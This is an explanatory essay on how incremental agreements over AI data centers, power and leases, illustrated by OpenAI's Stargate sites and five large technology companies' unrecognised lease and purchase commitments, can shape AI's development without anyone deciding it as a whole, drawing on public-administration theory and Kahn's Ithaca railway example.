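# How small commitments can settle the course of AI without an explicit decision

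## What it means to decide something by accumulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on specialized chips, which companies keep by the thousand in data centers, large buildings with heavy electrical supply and cooling. Between 2024 and 2026, technology companies, electricity utilities, lenders and governments signed many separate agreements to build data centers, fill them with chips and supply them with power. The parties to each agreement negotiated it and knew what they were signing. It is much less clear that anyone decided on the agreements as a whole, which together may shape how AI develops for years or decades.

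In October 2026, the research firm TrendForce estimated that capital spending by nine cloud providers (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) would reach $957 billion in 2026, a little over twice the 2025 figure, and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). These totals are only a proxy for worldwide capital spending on AI, because they include what these companies build for other purposes and leave out what everyone else spends on AI. They also don't measure how many machines are bought. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to grow by more than 90% in 2027 but shipments by only about 36%, in part because memory and other components have become scarce and expensive.

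A decision by accumulation happens when many incremental decisions together produce a fundamental change that nobody with authority over all of it ever considered as a whole. The terms "fundamental" and "incremental" come from a debate among scholars of public administration that began more than 50 years ago.

### Small steps and settled directions

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) described two ways an official could make policy on inflation. In the first, which he called the root method, the official ranks every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official then lists every possible policy, from abolishing all markets to removing all public controls, and chooses the one that scores best. In the second, the branch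 method, the official starts with one plain goal, such as level prices, considers one or two others that complicate it, disregards most of the rest, and compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the one in force. The branch method is usually called incrementalism. An incremental decision is a small change from the present state that people judge without reviewing the overall direction.

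Lindblom defended the branch method as well as describing it. According to a university summary, Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, he thought small steps were quicker to analyze and eventually served a broad enough set of interests. He also valued them as a way to correct errors. Officials using the root method settle their goals before they compare policies, but in the branch method, according to Lindblom's own comparison in the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, the choice of goals and the analysis of what to do are closely intertwined. As a side effect, officials can take many steps without ever writing down where they want the steps to lead, which matters a good deal for AI.

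In a 2015 review, *Incrementalism*, the political scientist Jonathan Bendor found that incrementalism as a complete strategy had almost disappeared, but its main elements were thriving in many fields, often alongside techniques for finding the single best option. Much data center planning probably combines the two. A developer may compare power prices across a dozen counties and pick the cheapest. The decision is still incremental with respect to AI, because the comparison doesn't cover how much computing a country should have.

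The sociologist Amitai Etzioni thought incrementalism left too much out, and in a 1967 article he proposed an alternative called mixed scanning. *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines it as a hierarchical way of deciding that combines higher-order, fundamental decisions with lower-order, incremental ones that work them out or prepare for them. A fundamental decision sets the direction for the smaller ones that follow. Cost alone is a poor guide to whether a decision is fundamental. A parliament that votes a modest sum to found a nuclear power program has made a fundamental decision, while a company that orders its fifteenth data center for far more money may have made an incremental one.

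In 1967, Etzioni illustrated this with weather satellites. Cameras that photographed the whole sky in fine detail, as often as possible, would produce more pictures than forecasters could handle. Cameras pointed only at regions with recent storms would miss storms elsewhere. He proposed using a wide-angle camera to cover the whole sky coarsely and a close-up camera to examine areas identified from the wide view. An official who follows the branch method examines some areas closely without the wide view, as if using only the second camera.

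Etzioni allowed for small decisions that come before the large one and prepare for it. For example, a utility studies a site, a county rezones it, and a company reserves turbines. In his scheme, somebody then makes the large decision. In a decision by accumulation, nobody does, and the preparations continue until they produce the result by themselves. A case qualifies only if the change is fundamental and nobody with authority considered it as a whole. Even a hurried vote in a legislature would count as considering it. The definition doesn't require secrecy or a bad outcome.

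### The Ithaca railway

The economist Alfred Kahn gave the problem its best-known name in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", and Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells his main example. In the 1950s a passenger railway served Ithaca, New York, where Kahn taught at Cornell University. The trains ran in all weather, but they were slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane whenever they could. Fares stopped covering costs, and the company shut the service down. The closure dismayed people even though they had mostly been traveling by other means.

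Kahn's explanation is that the travelers and the railway were making decisions of different sizes. Each traveler chose how to make one trip and assumed the train would still be running the next time. The railway had to make one long-term decision, whether to keep the service or end it, and it decided by adding up those trips. No one asked the travelers what the line was worth to them, and their ticket purchases didn't show it. As a test, Kahn suggested that each resident consider how much they would pledge every year, in prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running, and compare that with what they actually paid.

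A railway's ticket sales can fall far short of what it is worth to the people it serves. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents and a railway that costs $1 million a year to run. Each resident makes ten trips a year, eight in good weather by car or bus and two in snow by train, at $20 a ticket. The railway collects $400,000, loses $600,000 and closes. Yet each resident would have paid up to $150 a year, fares included, to keep the line. Of that, $70 is for the two trips they make and $80 is for knowing they could take a train on any other day when snow closes the road. Together they would have paid up to $1.5 million, so the closure leaves residents and railway together $500,000 a year worse off.

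Higher fares would not save the railway. If it charged the full $35 that each snow trip is worth to the passenger, it would still take in only $700,000, because fares cannot collect the $80 that each resident would pay for trains they do not board. A public-spirited resident would make little difference either. Giving up the car and making all ten trips by rail would add $160 to the railway's income, and about 3,750 residents would have to do the same before the line broke even, so each of them sensibly drives. A levy of $100 a head would pay for the line and leave every resident $50 better off than with no trains, but somebody would have to propose it to the town as a whole, because residents cannot choose it by buying tickets.

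The conclusion reverses if residents would pledge only $80 a year. The pledges then total $800,000, which is less than the line costs, so the town loses nothing on balance when the line closes. Ticket sales are the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from them whether the closure was a loss. Kahn wrote only that it is "not necessarily true" that customers would have voted for the outcome their purchases brought about, which allows that they sometimes might have. Likewise, even if nobody voted on the whole AI build-out, it doesn't follow that voters would have rejected it. That claim needs separate evidence.

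Ithaca is also an imperfect model for AI because its travelers were many and each trip was trifling, while nine companies account for all of TrendForce's $957 billion. A $10 billion contract is an enormous decision for the executives who sign it, but it is about 1% of what those companies are investing in 2026, and "small", for Kahn's purposes, has to mean small relative to the total. The railway's managers in Ithaca did make a large, explicit decision, but they had authority only over their own trains, and nobody else took up the question of what transport the town ought to have.

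The ecologist William Odum (1982), in *Tyranny of small decisions*, extended the argument to environmental damage, much of which he traced to "decisions that were never consciously made". His example was the coast of Connecticut and Massachusetts, which lost almost half of its marshland between 1950 and 1970. The loss resulted from hundreds of separate conversions of small tracts, and nobody had planned it.

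### Money gone, money owed and the price of leaving

Path dependence means that earlier choices change how expensive later ones are, or whether they are available at all. A marsh, for example, is hard to restore once it has been paved for a parking lot. Path dependence can occur even when everyone reasons well. Suppose, with invented figures, that electricity from a new gas plant would cost $70 per megawatt-hour over the plant's life, and electricity from a new, cleaner plant would cost $60. A utility that has built neither would correctly choose the cleaner plant. A utility that already has the gas plant would correctly keep running it, because it now pays only for fuel and upkeep, say $40 per megawatt-hour, while the cleaner plant would still have to be built and would cost $60.

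Lock-in is the strong form of path dependence, in which leaving the present course has become very difficult or impossible. There is no agreed threshold at which path dependence becomes lock-in, so asking who would lose what by changing course is usually more informative than arguing over whether a society is "locked in".

Path dependence and lock-in already appear in writing about AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, count path dependencies among the mechanisms that amplify AI's environmental harms. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, lists path dependence and lock-in among the social mechanisms likely to redirect AI's development, along with mobilization and countermobilization. Jedlička criticizes scenarios in which AI systems gradually erode human influence without meaningful opposition from society,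 arguing that they include the feedback that reinforces a trend but omit the feedback that checks it. These scenarios concern what AI might do once it is in use, but the objection also applies to the contracts people sign to build it, because refusals, lawsuits and cancellations can accumulate just as signatures can.

A sunk cost is money that has been spent and cannot be recovered. Because it is the same whether a project continues or ends, it is not a reason to choose either. Yet people often count the amount already spent when they work out what stopping a project would cost.

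An obligation still owed is money the buyer has not yet paid. The contract determines how much of it the buyer saves by stopping. A buyer who can cancel freely saves all of it, while one under a take-or-pay clause, which requires payment for a minimum quantity whether or not the buyer uses it, saves nothing on that minimum. Switching costs, by contrast, fall only on a buyer who leaves. These include moving the work elsewhere, adapting software to different chips and waiting for a replacement.

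To see the difference, suppose a company has spent $4 billion on a data center and needs another $6 billion to finish it. Demand has weakened, so the finished center would be worth only $5 billion. The half-built site would sell for $1 billion, and finding other premises for the company's customers would cost $0.5 billion. The table gives the result of each choice from today onward, in billions of dollars, under three sets of terms.

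| Terms | Finish | Stop | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company can cancel all its contracts | −6 + 5 = −1 | +1 − 0.5 = +0.5 | Stop |
| The company owes $3 billion of the $6 billion either way | −6 + 5 = −1 | −3 + 1 − 0.5 = −2.5 | Finish |
| The company can cancel everything, but switching costs $2.5 billion | −6 + 5 = −1 | +1 − 2.5 = −1.5 | Finish |

These sums don't include the $4 billion. In the middle row, the contracts halve what the company would save by stopping. That is enough to make a loss-making project worth completing, even though the data center is no more useful than before.

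The loss to society can differ from the loss to the company, however. The $3 billion goes to suppliers, and if they can sell the same transformers to someone else, society loses less than the company does. The loss can also reach people who signed nothing. If a utility builds a power plant for a customer who then disappears, other households may have to pay the unpaid part of the plant's cost (a stranded cost) through their electricity bills.

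Published figures rarely separate these categories. The server maker Dell reported $16.4 billion of revenue from AI servers for the quarter that ended in July 2026, along with $60.9 billion of AI orders and a backlog of $95 billion, according to EconoTimes. Most of that revenue is money Dell's customers cannot get back, since they could recover only the resale value of the machines. The backlog is equipment they have ordered but not yet received, and the total doesn't show how much they would owe if they canceled. A commitment, in the strict sense, is an obligation or a physical asset that makes stopping costly, so an announcement alone does not count as one.

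### Four parts of a trajectory and three questions

The course of AI development has at least four parts: how much computing capacity exists, what powers it, who owns it, and how fast AI abilities grow. An agreement can settle one of these and leave the others open.

Companies usually state the capacity of data centers in gigawatts (GW), a unit of electrical power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Schön and colleagues cite a 2024 projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that the world's data centers, for all uses including AI, would need 171 to 219 GW in 2030, against about 60 GW in 2023. The 2030 range is a forecast of demand, which is different from the capacity that companies have announced, contracted for, begun to build or switched on.

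A gas plant built to power AI chips may run for decades, through several generations of those chips, and a utility that has paid for one will want to keep selling its output even if demand from AI fades. Cleaner supply does not limit how much power is used. Schön and colleagues report that Google's emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, even though it bought more renewable power and improved its efficiency.

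Ownership can shift through a lease, a loan or a purchase of shares, without any new construction. Two countries might have the same number of gigawatts from the same fuels, but one might have its machines spread among a hundred firms and universities while three companies hold nearly all of the other's. AI would develop differently in the two countries, and electricity statistics would not show the difference.

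AI abilities are the least closely tied to any contract, and whoever signs for a data center commits to a pace of AI progress only indirectly, if at all. More computing capacity lets researchers train larger models and run more experiments, and developers have clearly paid for some of their progress this way. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. But better methods also raise abilities on the same machines, and a company may use a new data center just to serve its existing customers.

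Three questions help to establish what any particular set of agreements has settled:

1. Who decided what?
2. What do the steps add up to?
3. What would stopping cost?

To establish who decided what, you need names, dates and the scope of each person's authority. A county board that approves the height of a building has not approved a national level of electricity demand. But a parliament that debates and funds a national computing program may have come close to choosing a direction for AI. If so, it is wrong to say the course was decided by accumulation, at least in that country and for the part of the course that the program affects.

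Adding up the steps is hard because the same gigawatt can appear in a developer's announcement, a utility's forecast, a chip order and a lease, and anyone who adds the four together will count it four times. The total also has to measure something specific, and spending can't serve as a measure of capacity when server prices are rising as fast as TrendForce expects.

An estimate of what stopping would cost should leave out money already spent, include remaining obligations and the cost of switching, and identify who would pay. It should also be dated, because the cost can change over time. A tenant two years into a fifteen-year lease with no early exit still owes thirteen years of rent, but will owe nothing when the lease ends.

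## Stargate: from an announcement to ten gigawatts under contract

At the White House in January 2025, just after his inauguration, President Donald Trump announced a project called Stargate. The companies behind it were OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Oracle, which sells computing over the internet; and SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. They promised to invest $500 billion over four years in 10 GW of AI data centers in the United States. Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had begun about eight months earlier. *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that developers had originally planned a cryptocurrency mine there and expanded their designs after ChatGPT set off a boom in AI.

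Over the next fifteen months OpenAI signed contracts for the promised capacity in stages. In July 2025 it agreed with Oracle to develop another 4.5 GW. Together with Abilene, that made over 5 GW "under development", according to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025). In September the three companies named five more sites, two in Texas and one each in New Mexico, Ohio and the Midwest. OpenAI (2025) put the planned total at nearly 7 GW and the investment at over $400 billion in three years, and expected to secure the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. The companies chose the sites from more than 300 proposals from over 30 states. They had already set the total capacity when the states began competing over where the data centers would go.

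On April 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW, with more than 3 GW added in the previous 90 days. Amazon supplied 2 GW of that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. If the total had only just passed 10 GW, it was about 7 GW in late January, so OpenAI would have missed its December 2025 target but beaten the original 2029 date by years.

The wording of the goal had changed. In July 2025, OpenAI described a promise to invest $500 billion in 10 GW. By April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) described a promise to "secure" 10 GW, with no mention of the $500 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) makes clear that OpenAI had secured this capacity in signed contracts. A company can sign contracts for 10 GW in fifteen months, but building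 it takes much longer.

### Four ways to count a gigawatt

Capacity can be announced, contracted, under construction or operating, and Stargate's totals differ greatly between these stages. *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey that the research group Epoch AI published in April, is the best public count of the sites. It covers seven locations with a combined planned capacity of over 9 GW: the six already mentioned and a later addition in Saline Township, Michigan. The table combines the survey with newer figures.

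| Stage | April 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 GW in the United States by 2029 | A further 3.2 GW site, announced in July |
| Contracted | More than 10 GW | About 8 GW more, at one campus in Ohio |
| Under construction | A little over 8 GW planned at six sites, plus most of Abilene | The same six sites, with completion mostly expected at the end of 2028 |
| Operating | 0.3 GW, all in Abilene | 0.9 GW by September and probably 1.2 GW by December, all in Abilene |

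The rows overlap but don't cover exactly the same projects. For example, Amazon's 2 GW counts toward OpenAI's contracts, but none of it is at Epoch's seven sites. Still, when OpenAI declared the goal met, about 3% of the capacity it had promised was running at those sites.

The figure for construction is on the high side because it includes the full planned capacity of every site where work has started, even buildings that nobody has begun. In Milam County, Texas, one building had a steel frame in March 2026. In Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn mainly make servers, Epoch could see cleared land but no large data center.

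Companies also quote power in two ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. IT power is the electricity the computers use, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and everything else on the site. The Shackelford County campus in Texas has 1.4 GW of IT power. Epoch converts this to about 2 GW of facility power because the summers are hot and the water-saving cooling system uses more electricity. The table gives facility power for construction and operation, but the Ohio contract is for 8 GW of IT power, which would be more than 11 GW of facility power at the Texas ratio. OpenAI did not specify which measure its 10 GW referred to.

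OpenAI's capacity figures can be hard to reconcile, even within one document. In September 2025 it expected over 5.5 GW from three of the new sites and an expansion at Abilene, and 1.5 GW from the other two sites. These add up to more than 7 GW, but OpenAI gave a total of "nearly 7" that also included the original Abilene campus and projects with CoreWeave, another cloud company.

Dollar totals are even looser. Project Camellia, the 3.2 GW site announced in July 2026, is priced at $20 billion, according to Darth Sahara's *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (2026), published on a Russian technology site. Epoch puts the cost of Abilene, which has little more than a third of the capacity, at $31.2 billion including chips, so Camellia's price probably excludes them. Companies can also easily revise the totals they announce. OpenAI's overall infrastructure promise has gone from $1.4 trillion to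 a forecast of $600 billion by 2030, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's European Stargate plans shrink as Microsoft and Google take over capacity*. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027 as well.

### How Epoch reads a building site

No company has to publish how much of a data center is switched on, so Epoch AI estimates it from other evidence, which its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* logs by date. Satellite pictures show when contractors clear the land, put on a roof and install chillers, the machines that carry heat away. The chillers are especially useful because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment gives a good idea of how much computing it can hold. Epoch compares the pictures with company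 statements and with building and air-pollution filings, which include completion dates and blueprints.

At Abilene, the developer, Crusoe, had reported 103 MW of IT power for each of eight buildings, so Epoch mainly had to establish how many were running, which satellite images can't show directly. In September 2025, Epoch judged that Building 1 was in use, partly because many cars were neatly parked beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. For Building 2, Epoch relied on a state filing that gave a December completion date, and a January image was consistent with it.

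The method can be wrong about which buildings are operating. In its April survey, Epoch counted four buildings as operating, or 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. Epoch now estimates that Buildings 3 and 4 didn't start up until around May 23, although both looked complete from above in March. It has therefore halved its April figure to about 0.3 GW.

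Oracle gave the latest firm figure on September 10, 2026, when it told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power. Epoch lists all eight as operating from November 1, at 824 MW, but it inferred that date. Building 8 looked roughly the same in March as Building 3 had the previous September, so Epoch allowed it the same seven months to start up. Epoch's revised date for Building 3 implies that it took about eight months, which would put Building 8 in late November. Either way, the campus was probably complete or very nearly complete by December.

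Completion dates for the unfinished sites are rougher estimates. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, comparable projects have taken a median of two to two and a half years to get from land clearing to 1 GW. That points to the start of 2028 for Milam County, but Epoch chose the end of that year because delays are more likely than early finishes. It also added a year to its New Mexico estimate. These adjustments are part of the reason several sites have completion dates in late 2028.

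Plans for power have also changed during construction. In April, Epoch AI expected the New Mexico campus to run on natural gas microgrids. By July, according to its *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, the plan was for up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which make electricity from a fuel without burning it. In Shackelford County, the power company VoltaGrid at first had a permit for 709 MW of gas engines, less than half of what the campus needs. Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* that the state replaced it with a permit for 2,582 MW in November 2026, when construction was well underway. Texas could in principle have refused, but that would have left a large campus half built and short of power, a much greater consequence than refusing would have had a year earlier.

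### Abilene: the customer left and the project stayed

OpenAI's September 2025 plans included a "potential expansion" of 600 MW next to the eight buildings at Abilene. Later accounts put the same expansion at 900 MW, probably because 600 MW is close to its IT power and 900 MW covers the whole site. Contractors started clearing land for it in November 2025.

OpenAI then decided against the expansion. On March 6, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that talks had dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. According to The Information, a technology news outlet, OpenAI had turned the expansion down several weeks earlier. Oracle had reportedly meant to go ahead for a different AI customer before it gave up too. Sachin Katti, who runs computing infrastructure at OpenAI, wrote that the company "chose to put that additional capacity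 in other locations".

Bloomberg's unnamed sources also said that Crusoe and Meta, the owner of Facebook, had discussed leasing the site, and that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, had helped to arrange the talks. Babu and Singh of Reuters add that Nvidia reportedly wanted the new buildings to use its own chips and not those of its competitor AMD. Meta declined to comment, and if the talks took place, they did not lead to a lease.

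On March 27, three weeks after the first report, Crusoe (2026) announced that it would build the site for Microsoft. It plans two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each and a 900 MW power plant on the site. Crusoe expects to power up the first building in mid-2027, and Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that both will be operating by November 2027, at a cost of $25.5 billion. Together the two campuses would reach 2.1 GW, the capacity OpenAI had originally planned for Abilene.

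OpenAI's departure therefore removed no capacity from Abilene. It may have added some nationally, because OpenAI planned to get the capacity it needed at another campus. If Microsoft would otherwise have rented a similar site elsewhere, the two companies swapped places and the national total is unchanged. If not, and if OpenAI's new site would not otherwise have been built, the country gains up to 0.9 GW.

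Oracle owns the chips in the first eight buildings, but Microsoft will own those in the next two. Microsoft is not an outsider, since it holds about 27% of OpenAI, but a different company will still control the machines in those two buildings.

Crusoe had good reason to look for a new tenant as quickly as it did. It had partly cleared the land and had a design ready, and both would have lost much of their value without a tenant. The market also favored it. The Information reported that OpenAI's decision was not a sign of cooling demand for AI computing, and at least one other large company seems to have been interested. In a slump, the land might have stayed empty.

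By all accounts, OpenAI walked away from a negotiation over the Abilene expansion. The capacity had been announced, but strictly speaking, OpenAI had never committed to it, so the case also isn't evidence of how hard it is to leave a contract.

### Norway and Britain

Two European projects look at first like better evidence that the plans can shrink. In July 2025, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a 230 MW campus in the Arctic town of Narvik. Nscale, a British data center company, would build it and own it jointly with the Norwegian firm Aker. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* gave a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026 and described OpenAI as an "initial offtaker", an early buyer of the computing. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted about half of the capacity but never closed the deal.

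Microsoft also took OpenAI's place in Norway. In April 2026 it agreed to rent 30,000 more Nvidia chips at Narvik, on top of an earlier commitment of $6.2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI told ITPro that it was going ahead in Norway and would get its computing there through Microsoft (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*). If so, OpenAI may end up using some of the same machines under Microsoft's lease. The Decoder counted Norway as a site OpenAI had dropped entirely, which is accurate for the contract but misleading about the campus.

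Britain is a stronger case. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK in September 2025, and OpenAI paused it on April 9, 2026, without setting a date for resuming. OpenAI said it would move forward when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the project rested on a memorandum of understanding with the government. Preparations also seem to have been thin. The Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

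Google will reportedly rent capacity that OpenAI's pause left open at an Nscale data center in London. But the Stargate UK sites were in north-east England, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026), so Google's lease doesn't help them. The plan was also small. It began with 8,000 chips and could have grown to 31,000, while a single building at Abilene holds about 50,000.

Microsoft made a larger withdrawal in Britain, outside Stargate, in October 2026. It ended its involvement in Nscale's £2 billion data center at Loughton, Essex, after the grid connection date slipped to the 2030s, according to *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026). Microsoft had been the site's only publicly announced customer (Collins, 2026, *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*). Nscale says it remains committed to the site.

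Power probably explains much of the difference. Abilene was getting its own power plant and Narvik has plentiful hydropower, and each found a new tenant within weeks. A company that took over Loughton would wait years for electricity. This is only a guess from a few cases, but a site with power may be able to survive losing its customer, and a lack of power may be what causes a customer to leave.

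### Was there one decision?

Stargate could be a counterexample to the idea of decision by accumulation, because its announcement was so explicit. A president and three company heads named a number of gigawatts, a sum of money and a deadline at the White House.

The meaning of "Stargate" has since broadened, however. In January 2025 it was a venture among OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. By July, OpenAI was calling it its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included data centers with CoreWeave, foreign investment in the United States, and cloud services from Microsoft. Bloomberg described it in April 2026 as a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. Under the broader meaning, a 2 GW deal with Amazon could help OpenAI reach the original venture's target, even though Amazon had no part in that venture.

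In Etzioni's terms, OpenAI probably did make a fundamental decision about its own size, and the contracts that followed worked out the details. But the January announcement left open how much of the power would come from gas, who would own the chips and whether the buildout would stop at 10 GW. Companies and permit offices have been settling the first two questions site by site. On the third, OpenAI was already planning "beyond the initial 10GW goal" on the day it announced that it had reached that goal.

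The announcement is good evidence that OpenAI openly chose its own course, but weak evidence that the country chose one. The president publicly backed the plan, and his administration has since helped with federal land in Ohio. But the $500 billion was to come from companies and their investors, and Congress did not vote on the total. No one at the White House event had authority over Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta, which were expanding at the same time.

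### Why OpenAI wants more, and how free it is to stop

OpenAI's main reason for building is demand. Goldman (2025) reports in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters at Abilene in September 2025 that even the finished site and all the others would not be enough to serve ChatGPT. The company also describes a cycle it calls a flywheel, in which more computing lets it train better models, which attract more use and bring in revenue to pay for more computing. As evidence for the first step, it cites its training of GPT-5.5 at Abilene. OpenAI also argues that the companies and countries that can build computing capacity will help shape AI's future, and says it wants to keep its lead.

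The argument from demand is serious. If people want to use AI and there are too few machines, some go without, and prices probably rise. But, as with the train tickets in Ithaca, customers' purchases don't show whether the same people would choose 10 GW, or 20, with the power plants that come with it. The flywheel is path dependence, described by a company that welcomes it. Each round of building creates the means and the motive for the next, but the cycle can stall at any step, for instance if revenue doesn't keep up with use. Altman expected "booms and busts" along the way.

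OpenAI also says that it is building in a way that "preserves flexibility as technology and demand evolve", and that its partnerships "preserve optionality". There is some evidence for this. OpenAI left the Abilene expansion and two European projects, and as far as is publicly known, it paid no large penalty. Other companies own most of what it uses. At Abilene, for example, Crusoe put up the buildings and Oracle bought the chips. Altman has described an arrangement with Nvidia under which OpenAI could "pay as we go" for chips instead of buying them all up front.

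The largest test of that flexibility is in Pike County, Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium plant. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease there for about 8 GW of IT power, nearly ten times what Abilene has. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the campus. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW in 2028 and the rest by 2032, and will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available. The project still depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the later phases also need new power plants, some gas-fired, and that SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines.

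Paying later does not by itself give OpenAI the right to cancel, and the company has not published what it would owe if it pulled out before the buildings were ready. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover up to $105 billion of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI leaves and no other tenant appears, which suggests that someone thought the risk worth covering. OpenAI's flexibility also does little for anyone else, because the power plant in Pike County would remain even if the company left in 2033.

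## Leases and purchase contracts in the accounts of five technology companies

Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all larger than OpenAI, publish figures close to what they would owe if they stopped building. People in the industry call them hyperscalers because they run data centers on a huge scale. Each company files a report with the US Securities and Exchange Commission every three months, and notes to the accounts show how much rent it has promised to pay on buildings that aren't ready yet. Some also give totals for the goods and services they have agreed to buy. By the autumn of 2026 the five had promised roughly $1.27 trillion in rent on unfinished buildings, mostly data centers, and none of it yet counted as a liability on their balance sheets.

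### How a promise reaches the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* explains that, under American accounting rules, a signed lease generally goes on the balance sheet only when the building is available for use. Until then, the company mentions the future rent in a note to the accounts.

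In an invented example, a company signs a lease in 2026 for a data center that will open in 2028. The rent is $100 million a year for 15 years, with no right to leave early. On the day the company signs, its balance sheet doesn't change, but the total in its note on future leases grows by $1.5 billion. The landlord then spends two years building the data center. When it opens, the $1.5 billion drops out of the note, and the company records a liability of about $1.04 billion and an asset of about the same size for the right to use the building. The liability is smaller than the total rent because accountants discount later payments. At 5% interest, $1.04 billion in the bank in 2028 would be enough to pay all 15 years of rent.

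The rule has a sensible basis, since a tenant doesn't normally owe rent on a building the landlord hasn't finished. *Moody's flags $662 billion risk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes David Gonzales, an analyst at the credit rating agency Moody's, who described the leases as "yet to be on the balance sheet" and did not accuse the companies of avoiding a liability.

*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) traces a similar path for purchases in Alphabet's accounts. When Alphabet signs a contract for servers, it records neither an asset nor a debt, and the amount appears only in the text and notes of its report. Once the supplier delivers, Alphabet records the servers as an asset, but it starts to write off their cost only when they are ready to use. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had promised to buy $924.4 billion of goods and services. It also held $145.3 billion of property and equipment,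 mostly servers and data centers, that it had not yet put into service. Like Stargate's gigawatts, this spending passes through stages, and it provides computing only at the last one.

### Leases: from $662 billion to about $1.27 trillion

At the end of 2025, according to Moody's, the five companies had committed $662 billion to leases that had not begun, more than two-thirds of all their future lease payments. By August 2026, Reuters counted about $1.09 trillion in such commitments, nearly four times the $285 billion of lease liabilities already on the companies' balance sheets. The table breaks down the August figure, in billions of dollars, and shows more recent figures beside it.

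| Company | August 2026 count | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 329.1 | 329.1 (August figure) |
| Meta | 279.0 | 355.7 |
| Oracle | 260.0 | 288.0 |
| Amazon | 137.2 | 164.9 |
| Alphabet | 85.2 | 130.5 |
| Total | 1,090.5 | 1,268.2 |

The figures in the autumn column are from different dates. Those for Meta, Amazon and Alphabet are for September 30, and Oracle's, from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026), is for August 31. Microsoft's is carried over. Even with Microsoft's figure unchanged, the total has almost doubled since the end of 2025. Most of Meta's increase was already public in August, because the company had signed another $68 billion of data center leases in July, after the date of the accounts that Reuters used.

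Alphabet has the smallest total but is catching up. It had $23.9 billion of these leases in mid-2025 and more than five times as much 15 months later. Oracle's total jumped earlier, from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter of 2025, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Much of that increase was probably for Stargate, since Oracle had recently agreed to develop 4.5 GW for OpenAI. Oracle's leases generally run for 15 to 19 years, and the ones in the August count should begin between its 2027 and 2029 fiscal years, so the last of them could run until 2048.

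The total is an awkward measure of how fast the companies are expanding, because a lease drops out of it when the building opens. If the total fell next year, the companies might have stopped signing leases, or landlords might have finished many buildings. You could tell which by checking whether the liabilities on the companies' balance sheets had risen.

Each company decided on its own leases and told its investors about them. Journalists calculated the $1.09 trillion total from the five companies' accounts, and none of the companies needed anyone's permission to add to it.

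### Alphabet's two totals

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter ending in June contains two totals for purchases, $707.0 billion and $811.0 billion, and press reports have used both. The smaller total covers contracts with more than a year left to run. Most of that money is for long-term agreements that reserve suppliers' future production of servers, network equipment and components. The rest is for energy and content licenses. The larger total adds mainly open purchase orders, which are ordinary orders that suppliers have not yet filled.

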